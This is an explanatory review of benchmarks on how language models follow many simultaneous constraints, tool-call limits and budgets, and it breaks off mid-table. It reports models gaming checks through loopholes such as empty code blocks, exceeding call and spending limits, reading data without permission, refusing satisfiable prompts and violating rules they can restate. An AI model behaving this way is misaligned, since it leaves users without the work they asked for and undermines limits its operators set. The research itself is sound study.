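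The rate clearly does fall with very long lists. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, a 2025 test, models wrote a business report that had to include up to 500 specified keywords. Models rarely miss a keyword when given only one, but the best of 20 models included only 68% of the full 500. The decline is not always steady. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), the strongest models in the keyword test held up well at first, then dropped more sharply past a certain number of keywords. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* reports a distinct drop for nearly all its models beyond 15 constraints, after erratic results between 7 and 15.

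### Which rules suffer most

In Constraint Saturation Evaluation, models followed many rules almost perfectly when each was the only constraint, but less reliably when it was combined with others. The table compares the compliance rate for each rule on its own with its average rate over all prompts that contained it, which had from one to twelve constraints.

| Rule | Alone | Average over all prompts |
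|---|---|---|
| Exact number of paragraphs, each with a minimum number of sentences | 100% | 40% |
| Exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Last word of each sentence opens the next | 86% | 30% |
| Exact number of bullet points | 99% | 67% |
| Include certain words | 98% | 80% |
| No digits | 99% | 83% |
| Avoid a certain word | 98% | 90% |

Compliance with structural rules, such as exact counts of words, sentences or paragraphs, fell by 7.3% of its single-constraint rate with each added constraint. Compliance with lexical rules, which govern which words or letters appear, fell by 3.6%. The ratio of the two declines was 2.0 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 2.3).

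Vasileva explains the decline by distinguishing rules that the model must track throughout the answer from rules that need a single decision. To measure this difference, the benchmark also gives partial credit, so an answer of 48 words against a target of 50 scores about 0.96. Where partial credit was high but full compliance was rare, the model had evidently understood the rule but failed to follow it through. Compliance with these rules fell fastest as constraints were added, with a correlation of −0.58 between the size of the gap between partial credit and full compliance and the slope of the decline.

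Prohibitions show higher compliance than structural rules partly because of refusals and answers that break off early. Such answers usually contain no forbidden word and often no digits, so they pass those checks by default, but they almost never have exactly three paragraphs. The measured gap therefore widens as models give more of them.

Vasileva also tested contradictory prompts to see which rule models would break. When a required word contained a banned letter, models included the word in 73% to 100% of cases and avoided the letter in at most 7%. Adding other rules to the prompt hardly changed this pattern.

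### Are the failures really independent?

Vasileva argues that failures are nearly independent, so the joint compliance rate is roughly the product of the separate rates. Across 601 pairs of constraints, the correlation between failures averaged 0.067, on a scale where 0 means that two failures are unrelated and 1 means that they always occur together. Just over half the pairs were within 0.05 of zero. The highest correlations, around 0.5, were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences breaks both a sentence-count rule and a rule that the first letters of the sentences spell a given word.

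The headline figures do not fit this account. At eight constraints, the average per-constraint rate was 40.7%. Raising that to the eighth power gives a joint rate of about 0.075%, but the measured joint rate was 5.7%, about 75 times higher.

Differences between models explain some of the gap. Multiplying each model's own rate at eight constraints and then averaging the 15 results gives about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 supplies most of this, since 80.2% to the eighth power is 17%, while the majority of the models contribute next to nothing. In general, if a success rate $\theta$ varies, the average of its powers is at least as large as the power of its average:

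$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^k] \;\ge\; (\mathbb{E}[\theta])^k$$

The same inequality applies to prompts. Suppose each prompt has eight constraints, and a model meets 90% of them on half of the prompts and 10% on the other half, with independent failures within each prompt. Raising its 50% average to the eighth power gives a joint rate of 0.4%, but the true rate is above 21%, nearly all of it from the easier half. Prompts in Constraint Saturation Evaluation vary greatly in difficulty, because one may include several rules that models almost always follow while another may require an exact character count.

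Some responses also fail as a whole, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's often did when they lacked the requested answer tags. If all such responses failed every constraint and the rest passed every constraint, the model's joint rate at eight constraints would be close to its per-constraint rate of 30.2%, whereas the product rule gives a joint rate of practically zero. The difference would add two points to the average over the 15 models.

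Even a correlation of 0.067 matters when eight constraints must all hold. In the beta-binomial, a standard model of clustered outcomes, a correlation of that size between every pair of constraints raises the joint rate from under 0.1% to about 0.5%. Vasileva also takes the median correlation across language models, so a few models with strongly clustered failures barely affect the median, though they can contribute a lot to the average joint rate.

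The comparison with independence in Vasileva's paper does not settle why joint compliance falls. The paper reports that models beat the rate predicted if constraints were satisfied independently by 26 points at one constraint and by about 1 point at twelve. With one constraint, however, the joint rate and the per-constraint rate are the same, so a correct prediction would match exactly. The 26-point gap likely arises because the prediction uses rates averaged over all prompts, including those with many constraints. That would make the prediction too low for prompts with few constraints and too high for prompts with many, so the apparent approach to independence at twelve would be at least partly an artefact.

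In ComplexIF, a cleaner test, Xu and colleagues predicted each model's joint rate from its own per-constraint rate. All 14 models did better than predicted, by an average of 3 points at two constraints and 6 points at three. They attribute this to tasks that are hard throughout. Of 1,168 tasks they examined, all the models failed the same 421 and solved the same 46.

Failures cluster even more strongly in the part of ComplexIF that relies mostly on model judges. On tasks with 15 to 20 requirements, Qwen3 32B met 74.1% of individual requirements. If failures were independent, it would have met every requirement in less than 1% of these tasks, but it did so in 20.8%. There were only 24 of these tasks, so the exact figure is uncertain.

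Within one model, failures on a typical pair of compatible rules are close to independent. But multiplying the rules' individual compliance rates badly underestimates joint compliance when those rates are averaged over different models and prompts. *When Instructions Multiply* predicted joint compliance well because it used a separate rate for each model and rule, measured in prompts of the right length.

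Choosing easier rules helps a great deal, as the table of rules shows, so Vasileva goes too far in concluding that no selection of constraints can prevent the collapse. The correlations show only that few pairs help each other. The test also could not find much outright conflict, because the program had already removed combinations that cannot all be satisfied at once. At twelve constraints, it rejected about 98% of random draws. Ordinary prompts are not filtered this way and may well contain a clash like the one over line length.

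### How far the exact figures can be trusted

Several features of the set-up lower the scores in Constraint Saturation Evaluation, and the most important may be the output limit. Most models had 4,096 tokens for reasoning and answer together, while Claude Opus 4.7 had 16,384. Claude ranked tenth with the smaller limit and second with the larger one. DeepSeek V4 Pro's joint rate fell below half at three constraints, but at five when it had more tokens. More constraints usually need more reasoning, so a cap makes the decline look steeper. It also makes comparisons between models unfair.

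Refusals made up about half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on prompts that were possible to satisfy, and about 90% of their failures on the banned-letter rule. Llama models refused less than 1% of the time. A refusal is a failure for the user, but it is weak evidence of how many rules a model can handle at once. The results for Claude Opus 4.7 leave out 340 prompts that Anthropic's filter blocked and 57 other errors, together nearly 9% of the total. If the blocked prompts were harder or easier than average, its score is too high or too low.

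The verifiers made mistakes as well. In an audit of an earlier version with 30 constraint types, about 10% of the reported failures were doubtful or wrong, often because a model followed a rule and then broke it in a note explaining how it had complied. Scoring only the text inside answer tags fixed most of these cases. The final version still has one known fault. Its code for checking an ordering puzzle rejects some correct lists because of their layout, which accounted for about 27% of the failures sampled for that rule.

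Loopholes, by contrast, raise the scores. One rule requires an exact number of code blocks, and in 82.4% of the passing answers the blocks were empty, including all of those from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Another rule requires the sequence of sentence word counts to be the same forwards and backwards. In 83.3% of its passing answers, Llama 3.1 405B met this rule by writing a few sentences and then repeating them in reverse order. These answers follow the rules literally but would be useless to almost anyone.

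Many of the rules are also stranger than those in a normal prompt, such as requiring a text to state its own word count correctly. Vasileva describes twelve constraints as a stress test and says real systems typically have two to six, most of them broader than these. A model given a support-ticket prompt with a format, a word limit and a required number would probably comply much more often than the average curve suggests.

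The overall pattern still holds, since ManyIFEval and ComplexIF show the same fall in joint compliance with different rules and models. The factor of 0.922 and the joint rate of 5.7% are much less likely to apply in other settings, because they depend on this particular mixture of rules, models and token limits.

### Why planning did not help

If models fail because they start writing without thinking about how the rules fit together, planning should help. Vasileva tested this by instructing Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to plan before answering. Control runs had the same token allowance but no instruction to plan.

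With k constraints, the fitted per-constraint rate was $93.0\% \times 0.948^{\,k-1}$ without the plan and $90.2\% \times 0.952^{\,k-1}$ with it. Both formulas give 64% at eight constraints. Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the instruction to write a plan every time, but DeepSeek did so only 56% of the time.

One of Claude's answers shows why a plan may not be enough. Claude was asked to write seven sentences whose word counts read the same in both directions. It interpreted the task correctly, drafted the sentences, counted the words and corrected several mistakes, but it still miscounted. The final sentences had 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9 words, so two of the three pairs that should have matched were off by one.

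These models may also plan without being told to, in which case the instruction added little. Extra reasoning does help. On ComplexIF, GPT-OSS 120B satisfied every constraint 12.7% of the time at low reasoning effort and 23.1% at high effort, while its average output grew from 767 to 4,088 tokens. Xu and colleagues suggest that the additional text lets a model check its answer against the constraints. Both groups in Vasileva's experiment had the same room to reason, so only the instruction to plan differed.

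### Why retries gained less than expected

Vasileva also tried sampling five answers and counting a success if any one of them met every constraint. (A third experiment, in which models corrected their own answers, moved the threshold by a constraint or so at best.) If each answer has an independent chance $s$ of complying, the chance that at least one of five does is

$$1 - (1 - s)^5$$

A joint rate of 20% would rise to 67%. In practice, the joint rate rose by at most 22 points for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 and 24 for Llama 4 Maverick, compared with predicted gains of 53, 54 and 51 points. These gains were roughly two fifths of those predicted and moved the threshold by one or two constraints.

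The models were failing on the same prompts, even though their five answers were almost always different texts. A model that always succeeds on a fifth of its prompts and never on the rest would have a joint rate of 20% whether it had one attempt or five. Real models fall between this extreme and full independence between attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows the same effect in mathematics problems and in attempts to bypass a model's safety training. On any single problem, repeated attempts bring the success rate towards 100% exponentially fast, but the average over many problems improves more slowly because the hardest ones hold it back.

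Differences between prompts can explain why neither constraints nor attempts behave independently, which Vasileva treats as two separate matters. They raise the joint rate above the product of the average rates, because easy prompts pass in full. They also make retries less useful, because the hard prompts keep failing. A company that retries failed ticket summaries will fix those the model sometimes gets right. If a summary fails five times on the same rule, a sixth attempt is unlikely to help, and the company would do better to change the rule or enforce it in code.

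## What happens when constraints cover tools, permissions and call limits?

Checking rules about tools requires more than the finished answer. CCTU, a March 2026 benchmark by Ye and colleagues, includes a verifier that checks every step while the model is working. Each of the benchmark's 200 tasks combines several kinds of constraint.

In one sample task, the model must say which is older, the telephone or a monument identified only through a chain of clues. The clues lead from a philosopher known for an allegory (Plato) to Athens, democracy, Benjamin Franklin, Pennsylvania and the Liberty Bell. The model must look up each link with a tool instead of answering from memory. It has at most 20 rounds, and each set of tool calls uses one, as does the final answer. It may call the tool that identifies philosophers only once, and must do so before it calls the tool for biographies. Its answer must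 end with a full stop.

### How CCTU adds and enforces constraints

CCTU takes its questions from FTRL, an earlier set of tool-use tasks. A quarter need one lookup, a quarter need several independent lookups, a quarter need a chain in which each lookup depends on the one before, and the rest mix chains with independent lookups. Tasks come with about nine tools on average. CCTU adds constraints from 12 categories in four groups. Each task has constraints from 4 to 12 of these categories, with an average of seven.

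| Group | Constraint | What happens after a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | Rounds of interaction | The run ends |
| Resource | Total number of tool calls | The system ignores the extra calls |
| Resource | Calls to one particular tool | That tool becomes unavailable |
| Behaviour | Order of calls | The system rejects the call and names the tool that must come first |
| Behaviour | Tools that must run together | The system rejects the call |
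| Behaviour | Number of calls made at the same time | The system ignores calls above the maximum, and the model cannot finish if it stays below the minimum |
| Toolset | Permitted tools and parameters | The system treats the call as invented |
| Toolset | Required parameters | The call fails |
| Toolset | Type of each parameter | The call fails |
| Response | Length, format and content (three categories) | The model must write the answer again |

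The six rules in the support-ticket example cover all four groups. "Search before any read" is the behaviour constraint, and the restriction to two tools is the toolset constraint.

An older model, Qwen3 32B, wrote most of the added constraints. It first produced a correct solution to each task, with access to the list of unsolved lookups and the tools' source code. It then added constraints consistent with that solution, including each suitable category with a probability of 50%. The toolset constraints were already in the tool descriptions. Qwen also wrote the checking code. Graduate students reviewed everything and corrected 44 tasks and the checking code for 54.

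During a test run, the verifier checks each output before the system acts on it. If the output breaks no rule, the system carries out the tool calls or accepts the answer. Otherwise, the model receives a message describing the specific violation, such as calling a tool twice when the limit is one call. CCTU therefore tests both whether models follow the rules and whether they recover after code identifies the rule they broke.

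### Solve Rate and Perfect Solve Rate

CCTU has two main scores. Suppose there are *N* tasks, and task *i* has $Q_i$ lookups and $C_i$ constraints. Let $q_{ij}$ be 1 if the model completes lookup *j*. Let $s_{ik}$ be 1 if it never violates constraint *k*, and let $r_{ik}$ be 1 if it violates the constraint but later repairs the violation. All of these are otherwise 0. Then

$$\text{Solve Rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{Q_i} q_{ij}\prod_{k=1}^{C_i}(s_{ik}+r_{ik})$$

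$$\text{Perfect Solve Rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{Q_i} q_{ij}\prod_{k=1}^{C_i}s_{ik}$$

Solve Rate counts solutions with repaired violations and Perfect Solve Rate does not, so Perfect Solve Rate can never be higher than Solve Rate. Both also require the model to complete the task, so neither is a joint compliance rate.

Suppose the company tests its model on ten tickets. In five runs, the model finds and reads the ticket without breaking any rule. In another, it tries to read before searching, but the system rejects the call and the model does everything correctly from then on. In the seventh, it cuts a 95-word draft to 78 words after the verifier flags the length. In the eighth, it follows all six rules but never finds the ticket, and reports this in valid JSON. The last two runs each end with an unrepaired violation. The Solve Rate is 70% and the Perfect Solve Rate is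 50%, while the model complied strictly in 60% of runs. If the search tool were worse, both of CCTU's scores could fall even if the model followed the rules just as often.

*EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), a test with 304 tasks and priced tools, has a similarly demanding score. Strict success requires a correct response, any required evidence and no budget violation.

### Results for nine models

Ye and colleagues ran each of nine models three times with thinking mode on and three times with it off. In thinking mode, the model writes extended reasoning before it answers or acts. The table shows the averages.

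| Model | Solve Rate, thinking on | Perfect Solve Rate, thinking on | Solve Rate, thinking off | Perfect Solve Rate, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.50% | 18.17% | 20.33% | 16.00% |
| GPT-5.1 | 22.83% | 16.50% | 18.17% | 14.17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.17% | 14.83% | 34.50% | 15.50% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 20.33% | 14.83% | 18.17% | 10.00% |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 24.83% | 10.67% | 21.33% | 7.00% |
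| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.33% | 10.50% | 19.00% | 10.17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 18.00% | 9.00% | 17.00% | 6.50% |
| OpenAI o3 | 11.83% | 8.17% | 11.50% | 8.00% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.33% | 7.67% | 22.67% | 10.67% |

No model completed a fifth of the tasks without a violation. GPT-5.2 had the best Perfect Solve Rate, 18.17%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Solve Rate, 34.50%. With 200 tasks, a score of 18% has a margin of error of about ±5 points, so GPT-5.2's lead over GPT-5.1 may be due to the choice of tasks. Claude's lead on Solve Rate is much larger.

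Every model violated at least one constraint in more than half of its runs, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in up to 86.83%. Models most often violated resource and response constraints. Among the resource constraints, they most often exceeded the limit on total tool calls. Ye and colleagues suspect that training encourages this by rewarding models for eventually finishing a task through trial and error. In their written answers, models mostly broke content rules. They tended to summarise the tool results and leave out something the prompt required.

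Fewer errors involved nonexistent tools or parameters, missing parameters, or wrong parameter types. These errors make a call fail immediately, so the model has to use another call.

Longer tasks were not always harder. GPT-5.2's Perfect Solve Rate fell from 24.67% on single lookups to 10.00% on the mixed tasks, but Qwen3.5 Plus's rose from 5.33% on single lookups to 21.33% on chains. With thinking mode on, five of the nine models did better on chains than on single lookups, which suggests that the number of steps was not the main difficulty.

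### Fewer violations or more repairs

With thinking mode on, about 74% of GPT-5.2's successful runs contained no violation, compared with 43% of Claude Opus 4.6's. GPT-5.2 broke fewer rules than Claude but often failed to recover when it did break one, while Claude repaired more violations.

The correction rates support this account. Claude repaired 65.36% of its violations, while all the other models repaired less than 60%, and o3 repaired only 18.57%. Models were better at correcting toolset errors, such as a missing parameter, than behaviour or response violations, though some still left toolset errors uncorrected.

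Even Claude's correction rate leaves many runs unfinished. If repairs were independent, a model that fixes 65% of violations would fix every violation in a three-violation run only 27% of the time. A high correction rate also helps little if a model makes many mistakes or cannot complete the lookups. With thinking mode on, DeepSeek V3.2 repaired 52.77% of its violations but had a Solve Rate of only 18.00%.

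If the ticket company's system blocks forbidden calls and the summaries can wait for another draft, the company would probably get more finished summaries from the model that repairs well. If the first attempt takes effect immediately, the company should prefer the model that breaks the rules less often.

### Thinking mode has mixed effects

Turning on thinking mode raised the Perfect Solve Rate for seven models and lowered it for two. Seed 2.0 Pro gained the most, at 4.83 points, while Gemini 3 Pro and o3 each gained less than half a point.

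Kimi K2.5 lost 3 points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.67. Ye and colleagues attribute both losses to overthinking, but Claude's loss is smaller than the variation between its runs, so it may be due to chance. The evidence for Kimi is stronger. In one case, Kimi had to find the location of a clash between Israel and Palestine. With thinking mode off, it tried the two names in turn and found the answer. With thinking mode on, it tried to work out other locations and never found the answer.

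The overall score can also hide changes in opposite directions. With thinking mode on, GPT-5.1 broke the limits on particular tools less often but exceeded the limit on total calls much more often, possibly because it planned its use of scarce tools more carefully and explored more with the others.

Correction rates rose noticeably for Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 Plus. The other models showed no such gain, and some corrected fewer violations. In one run, Seed 2.0 Pro received verifier feedback to call certain tools at the same time. It reasoned that it had already called one of them and did not need to call it again, so it never got the information it needed.

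### How much of the failure comes from the constraints?

The original FTRL questions were already hard without the added constraints, so the 18.17% is not evidence that constraints caused more than 80% of attempts to fail. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (August 2025) tested a dozen model settings on the original questions in *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments*. On the 50 questions that need only one lookup, Claude 4.0 Sonnet succeeded 36% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 30% and GPT-4o 26%. The best result among the models they had not trained themselves was 44%, from Qwen3 32B with reasoning turned off.

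CCTU's Solve Rates on single lookups are in a similar range, from 15.33% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 38.00% for Claude Opus 4.6, but the two sets of models do not overlap, and those in CCTU are newer. Ye and colleagues did not publish results for the nine newer models on the same tasks without the added constraints, so readers cannot calculate how much the constraints changed each model's Solve Rate.

The missing figure matters a great deal. Let *U* be the rate at which a model solves the tasks without added constraints and *P* its Perfect Solve Rate. The share of its failures that appear only when the constraints are added is roughly

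$$\frac{U-P}{1-P}$$

For GPT-5.2 on single lookups, with thinking mode on, *P* is 24.67%. The constraints account for about a quarter of its failures if it would solve 44% of these tasks without them, and for nearly three quarters if it would solve 80%. The older results make 44% plausible, but GPT-5.2 is a much stronger model than those tested in 2025.

For the longer questions, the FTRL paper reports the average share of lookups completed. That average is an upper limit on the share of questions a model solved in full, because each fully solved question counts as 100%. Across all four question types, the limit was 56% for Claude 4.0 Sonnet, 46% for Qwen3 32B without reasoning, 42% for GPT-4o and 32% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those models would not have exceeded these limits even if they had followed every added rule.

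Some of the difficulty seems to come from the tools. FTRL's tools were deliberately given extra functions and parameters and more complicated input types. Each tool is a local program that returns the expected answer only when the model enters suitable values. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 32% of the single-lookup questions, more than GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that success depends partly on guessing the right input. Training on similar tasks raised Qwen3 14B's score from 42% to 52%.

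Extra reasoning could also hurt performance without added constraints. Qwen3 32B solved 44% of the single-lookup questions with reasoning off and 28% with it on. The gap is eight questions out of 50, so its size is uncertain, but it makes it less likely that constraints explain all of the losses from thinking mode on CCTU.

Hard lookups can cause violations too. The checking code for the philosopher tool counts every call, even one that returns nothing useful. A model that enters the wrong term has used its only permitted call, yet its prompt also includes an instruction to correct failed calls and keep trying until it succeeds. In another task, finding the combined wattage of two kitchen appliances takes two lookups, so the students raised the limit from one call to two. That makes the task possible but leaves no room for a failed call. The limits may also be tight in general, because Qwen3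 32B could see the tools' source code when it found its solutions, and the tested models could not.

*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) shows how to separate a budget's effect from the task's difficulty. It asks agents (models that work through a task by calling tools) to turn their own abilities into cheaper programs, and normally stops them when their budget runs out. In a second experiment, the prompts still stated the budgets, but the system no longer stopped agents that exceeded them. Some agents improved substantially, but most of the weak runs remained weak. Rerunning CCTU with the same models and the limits switched off would show how much its constraints lower performance.

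The finding that models violate rules in more than half of their runs is therefore stronger evidence about compliance than the low Perfect Solve Rates are. But it comes from one set of 200 question-answering tasks with made-up tools. The tasks are short, so they do not test whether models become less likely to obey prohibitions over a long session. The newest of the nine models date from early 2026, and later ones may do considerably better.

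### Some violations cannot be repaired

In CCTU, the verifier usually stops an extra or premature call before it changes anything outside the conversation, so Solve Rate can reasonably count the violation as repaired. In a system without such a check, the call goes through. The model can still correct a wrong format afterwards, but not an exceeded limit, because the calls it has already made still count.

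Claude's Solve Rate of about 34% is therefore a poor forecast for a system that lets every call through. If all the repaired violations in its successful runs were in the written answer, the rate could stay at 34%. If every successful run with a repaired violation included a call that should never have happened, the rate would fall to the Perfect Solve Rate of about 15%. The published scores do not show where between these figures the true rate would be.

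Whether a violation is reversible also depends on what the system controls. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls a side effect reversible if the software running the agent can restore the earlier state from a recent snapshot without outside help. By this definition, a file change that the software holds in memory until someone confirms it is reversible, but a sent email is not. *Revisable by Design* (2026) similarly distinguishes the model's context, which developers can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which they can restore only in part. In either case, the tokens and time already used can't be recovered.

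| Violation in the ticket example | What can still be done |
|---|---|
| The summary has 95 words | The model can shorten it before anyone uses it |
| The model tries to read a ticket too early, and the system blocks the call | The model can search first and then read, with no harm done |
| The model reads a ticket it had no permission to read | The company can delete the text from the model's context, but the disclosure has happened |
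| The model makes a fifth call | Nothing can bring the total back to four |
| The model emails a wrong summary to a customer | The company can send a correction |

Violations of access constraints are especially hard to undo. If a model reads a ticket without authorisation, deleting the ticket from its context stops the model from using it again but does not remove copies from logs or from other services that have already received the text. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that, for disclosures in general, restoring a local file does not prove that nobody saw its contents.

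Payments and sent messages need what database engineers call compensation, a second action that offsets the first, such as a refund. Few agent systems seem ready for this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier work, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back changes.

An attempted repair can add a violation. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) studies cases in which a tool carries out an action but the agent receives an error or no reply. If the agent tries again, it may send the same email or make the same payment twice, so it first needs to check whether the action has already happened.

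A limit on cost is harder to enforce than a limit on the number of calls, because a system can count a call before making it, but the call's cost is often known only afterwards. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents exceeding their budgets, tested a gateway that checks spending after each call returns. The gateway could block the next call but not the one that crossed the limit, and the average overspend equalled the cost of that call. To keep spending strictly below a limit, a system has to estimate the highest possible cost of each call and block the call in advance if that cost would break the limit.

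### Models overspend when nothing stops them

CCTU blocks calls above the limit. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead gave models a call budget and counted their calls without blocking any. Their wider study tests GPT-5.5 and six open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on six sets of questions, using a web search tool and a calculator.

In the budget experiment, a model received 500 questions one at a time and decided for each whether to search the web. The total budget was always $10,000, and the price of a search varied. At $25 the budget covered 400 searches, and at $100 it covered 100. Each prompt stated the price, the total budget, the number of questions answered so far and the number of searches already made. In one version, the prompt also stated how many searches the model had left. In the other, the model had to work this out from

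$$\text{searches left} = \left\lfloor \frac{10{,}000 - \text{price} \times \text{searches made}}{\text{price}} \right\rfloor$$

When the prompt stated how many searches were left, most models searched less as the price rose but still systematically exceeded the budget. Qwen3 30B-A3B stayed closest to it, followed by GPT-OSS 120B. Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B responded only weakly to the price. Gemma 3 27B and the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3 30B often overspent even when a search cost more than $50, so that the budget covered fewer than 200 searches. When the models had to calculate how many searches were left themselves, none of them kept their use under control.

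Models exceeded the budget even though the arithmetic was simple and the prompt contained every number, so a company should at least state how many calls remain. The prompt's wording may also explain some of these failures, because it stated the budget without a rule such as "never exceed it", and its listed rules covered only when a search was necessary. The models that Wu and colleagues describe as exceeding the budget are all open-weight and relatively small, so the result may not apply to stronger models.

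Many of the calls were also unnecessary. On GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers, Gemma 3 27B used the calculator 94% of the time and scored 0.56 out of 1, compared with 0.59 without one. With perfect hindsight, it could have scored 0.67 by using the calculator on only 8% of the problems. On a task about describing people, places and products, GPT-5.5 searched for 32% of the questions and scored 0.85, the same as without searching. With the best possible choice of searches, it would have searched for 39% of the questions and scored 0.94.

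These hindsight scores are upper limits, because they use results that no model could know in advance. They do show that a model can waste many of its permitted calls. When Wu and colleagues kept only a model's first calls, up to the limit, those calls were often not the most useful ones. This mismatch generally grew as the limit increased.

### How well models use a fixed budget

A system can guarantee that a model stays within a limit by stopping it there, but the model may already have used the whole budget on the wrong things. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, August 2026) tested this by giving models six problems at once with a single budget for all of them.

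The benchmark has 50 such sets each in mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning. In one setting, the model answers without tools and has a budget of output tokens. In the other, it works in a computer environment with a budget of tool actions, and it sees how many it has used and how many remain. Once that budget runs out, the system blocks further actions that count toward it but lets the model submit the answers it has.

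Each model's budget was either 20% or 80% of what it normally used on the same kind of set. The researchers also ran each problem separately, five times at each of several budget levels, and used the results to calculate how the model could best have divided the shared budget among the six problems. The difference between the score expected from that split and the model's actual score measures how much it lost through poor allocation.

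The table gives the average number of correct answers out of six for programming problems with tools.

| Model | Actual score, 20% budget | Best split, 20% budget | Actual score, 80% budget | Best split, 80% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.60 | 4.90 | 4.10 | 5.53 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 2.78 | 2.96 | 4.72 | 5.46 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.02 | 3.90 | 4.06 | 5.06 |
| Hy-3 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.38 | 3.56 |
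| GPT-5.5 | 1.92 | 2.00 | 4.80 | 5.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.24 | 3.56 | 4.52 | 5.08 |

The best split beat the model's own in 71 of these 72 comparisons, which covered six models, three subjects, two settings and two budget levels. The two tied in the remaining comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 on mathematics with tools and a 20% budget. Without tools, the models' own splits produced an average of 1.16 fewer correct answers per set than the best splits.

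The best split is hard to match because it is chosen with knowledge of how each problem turned out. It also picks the highest success rates from only five runs per level, so it will sometimes pick a lucky result. A simpler comparison, which gives each question a sixth of the budget, avoids most of this problem. Without tools and with the 80% budget, this equal split also did better than several models' own choices. Wang and colleagues count three of the six models in their summary but name four in their results.

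At the 20% level, some budgets were too small to be realistic. Divided equally among problems, GPT-5.5's budget came to 38 tokens per olympiad mathematics problem and 6 per abstract reasoning problem. GPT-5.5 normally writes so little on these tasks that a fifth of its usual output is hardly enough for an answer.

The reasons for the losses changed with budget size. The researchers examined problems that the best split of the budget would have covered but the model failed to solve in the setting with tools. With the 20% budget, four of the six models most often failed because they had used the budget on other problems. This explained 95% of such failures for Hy-3, 66% for GPT-5.5 and 59% for Claude Opus 4.8. With the 80% budget, four models most often failed because they stopped after making some progress. DeepSeek V4 Pro did this in 67% of these cases, although it had solved the same problems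 when given them alone.

Without tools, models also tended to use too much of their budget on the earliest problems. Accuracy was lower on the sixth problem than on the first for every model at both budget levels, even though the order was random. For the ticket company, this suggests giving each ticket its own limit of four calls rather than setting a shared limit of 40 for a batch of ten. With a shared limit, a difficult ticket near the start could use up the calls that later tickets need.

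Instructing three models to look at every problem before taking a second paid action on any of them helped in some subjects. With a 20% budget, this raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's programming score from 2.60 to 4.10 and also helped GLM-5.2 and Hy-3. Results were mixed in mathematics and abstract reasoning. Programming tests quickly show whether a solution works, so a first look probably gives the model more information about where further effort would help.

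Models can sometimes save a budget for later when the task is more abstract. *AllocBench* (2026) tested versions of Claude Haiku and Claude Opus along with GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than any in CCTU. In an abstract game with coloured draws, all four waited more than 70% of the time to see whether a colour came up repeatedly before spending budget on it. When they instead had to choose which reusable scripts to write for a stream of problems, all four tended to write one as soon as they saw a new type of problem. In their written reasoning, the models estimated how often a colour would return in the game, but in the tool version they focused on the current problem and mentioned the budget only when it was nearly gone.

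## Why do models break constraints they can restate?

Some models exceed their call limit even when every prompt states how many calls they have left, so including a rule in the prompt does not guarantee that a model will follow it. Five explanations are plausible, and each predicts a different pattern of failures.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Forgetting | The model cannot restate the rule, and repeating the rule restores compliance |
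| Competition from later requests | Violations begin when a new request pulls against the rule, and a neutral message causes fewer |
| Patterns in the context | Earlier answers that break the rule make the next violation more likely, even if nobody asks for a change |
| Training that rewards finishing | The model breaks rules that make the task harder to complete |
| The model's own judgment | The model follows instructions that fit its trained preferences more often than those that don't |

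A model may also lack the ability to meet a constraint. A model that counts badly can exceed an 80-word limit even if it can restate the limit and no other request competes with it. Several causes can act together, so evidence for one rarely rules out the others.

### Correct restatements, non-compliant proposals

Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, tested forgetting directly with a benchmark called DriftBench. It contains 38 research briefs from 24 fields. Each brief gives a research question, five to eight hard constraints, such as a budget cap or a minimum sample size, and three to five banned moves. The model has to write a research proposal that respects them, in one of four conditions:

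- The model writes a single proposal.
- The conversation has six turns, and the user keeps saying "Continue."
- The conversation has six turns, and the user applies pressure with requests such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component."
- The user applies the same pressure, but the model must also go back over the brief after turns 2 and 4.

Seven models worked on each brief twice per condition, producing 2,116 usable runs. The system prompt instructed the models to put fidelity to the brief first, track the constraints and avoid needless complexity.

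After each of the first five turns of a longer conversation, Kruthof copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy to restate the objective, constraints and banned moves, so the answers never entered the main conversation. Average accuracy on the last probe was 97.3%. The shortfall came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose answers often hit an output limit. Raising the limit increased its accuracy to 100%.

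The main measure, the "knows-but-violates" rate, is the share of pressure runs in which the model restated the brief with at least 80% accuracy after turn 5 but then wrote a final proposal that scored below 4 out of 4 for keeping the hard constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each judged all seven models.

| Model | Knows-but-violates rate, judged by Opus 4.6 | Knows-but-violates rate, judged by GPT-5.4 | Individual constraints not fully met, judged by Opus 4.6 |
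|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |
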